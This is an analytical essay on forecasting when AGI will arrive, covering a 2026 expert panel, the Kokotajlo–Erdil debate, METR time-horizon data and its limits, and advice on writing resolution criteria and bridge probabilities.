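In spring 2026, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave its views on AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Later that month, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

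| Forecaster | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Panel, superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% |
| Erdil | "Full automation" | Median 2040 |
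| Lifland and colleagues | A "Superhuman AI Researcher" | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" before 2028 | 35–65% |

The panel's definition of AGI is unusually exact. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system must outperform a 2025 professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the same milestone as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a field may be far better than someone at the 90th percentile, so a machine could pass the first standard years before the second.

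People often drop the condition and shorten the panel's answer to "AGI by 2050". If a single expert held the median views, her chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75 per cent in 2065, and interpolating linearly between 2050 and 2065 gives her an unconditional median of about 2057.

The event is also an agreement among panellists, so it depends on how future panellists read the definition. Turing's forecast about educated opinion had the same difficulty. An earlier question to the panel raised a related problem. It asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. Everyone might expect a minority to choose "rapid progress" whatever happens, so a forecast that 30 per cent will choose it does not mean a 30 per cent chance of rapid progress. Readers noted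 in a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* that the Institute later revised its report because of an error over this framing.

In the debate, the two men may have been giving odds on slightly different things. Patel summarizes their disagreement as being about whether AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. But Erdil explains his 10 to 20 per cent as the chance of a particular route, in which AI systems repeatedly improve AI research with a roughly fixed stock of computers and data. If AI surpassed every expert with the help of many new data centres, that would fit Patel's summary but not Erdil's route. "Full automation" could cover office work, all work, or only what machines could do if employers let them. Erdil's forecasts for 2027 are far more definite. He expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam, and robots that fold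 laundry at roughly human speed.

Lifland and colleagues define their Superhuman AI Researcher as arriving roughly when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This definition captures what matters to the company, but no company is likely to face exactly that choice, so someone will have to judge what it would have done. They describe Top-Expert-Dominating AI first as able to automate all white-collar work and then as better than top experts at virtually all tasks. Their revised date, however, looks like a change of belief. Kokotajlo had previously given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues moved the date because METR's finding about Anthropic implied a speed-up from AI that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance.

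People extend METR's time horizon measurements into forecasts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in about nine and a half months, or in about a year and a half at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

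Neither calculation shows when a machine could do a month of somebody's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and that the human times come from people who are new to the project, like newly hired contractors. Horizons also differ enormously between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported that they had been 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and that one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. According to the same note, there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or with none, because none of METR's tasks included an exchange with a person.

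Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A steady doubling time can hide changes in how fast the systems are improving.

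### What a forecaster should write down

The forecaster should first settle the resolution criterion, the written rule for deciding whether the forecast came true. For a forecast about a test, it should state which version counts, what software and memory the model may use, how much it may spend, and whether one success is enough. For a forecast about a job, it should name the employer or panel that will judge the work. The forecaster should also say which wording prevails if two conflict.

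A forecast should state the bridge claim separately and give it its own probability. Someone who thinks that Olympiad gold would amount to AGI should record how likely an AI is to win gold and how likely AGI would be if it did. If an AI wins gold and the jobs remain, everyone can see which number was wrong. It also helps to give the second probability separately for each method the AI might use, as Sanderson did in words rather than numbers, because the forecaster will later want to say that the method mattered.

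When a definition changes, the record should say so and keep the old one running beside the new. The forecaster with the 0.32 might have kept a log like this:

| Entry | Chance that machines do the tasks | Chance of general AI if they do | Forecast, old definition | Forecast, new definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: first forecast | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | – |
| September: machines do the tasks | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | – |
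| October: failures at unrelated jobs suggest a narrow method | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| November: "general AI" must now also learn on the job | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

According to the log, the machines' success raised her forecast, evidence about their method then lowered it, and a new definition caused the last drop. Someone who saw only her first and last forecasts, 0.32 and 0.1, would think that ten months of progress had made general AI much less likely.

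### Meeting the criterion without the thing people wanted

A forecaster who commits to a fixed criterion may later find that it was the wrong one. If Patel had defined AGI in 2023 as winning Olympiad gold, he would have had to say it had arrived in 2025, even though no machine could do most office jobs then. Sanderson points out that students can train for many Olympiad problems too.

The difficulty is worse for AI than for most subjects, because companies can train models on anything a computer can mark. METR notes that for a computer-marked test not to overestimate at all how well models do real work, it would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training exercises. Forecasters who insist on clear criteria will therefore tend to choose exactly the tasks that machines learn first. Sanderson doubts that posing good questions could ever become a benchmark, since nobody can quantify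 how good a conjecture is. Mathematicians took about a century to agree on the value of the ideas about symmetry that grew into group theory. The French Academy of Sciences would have been a poor judge of those ideas, since it rejected the young Évariste Galois's work.

Current models show evidence of this gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

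Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because they compare different collections of tasks and his benchmark figures are estimated from a general index rather than measured directly. But the direction of the difference agrees with METR's finding that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work than when a program checks it.

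The objection is right that a criterion may not match what people care about, but this does not justify leaving the criterion open, because then a forecaster could never turn out to be wrong. She can instead publish two probabilities, such as a 0.9 chance that a machine passes a certain test by 2030 and a 0.5 chance that a machine that passes can also do ordinary jobs. If a machine passes but cannot do the jobs, she can still record the pass, and she has learned something about her second estimate.

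When no program can mark the work, forecasters have to rely on human judges, whose standards may rise as machines improve. An employer could check for this by keeping a sample of its employees' work from the year of the forecast and mixing it, unlabelled, with the machines' work in every later round of judging. If the judges start to reject human work that they would once have accepted, their standards have risen, and the employer can see by how much.
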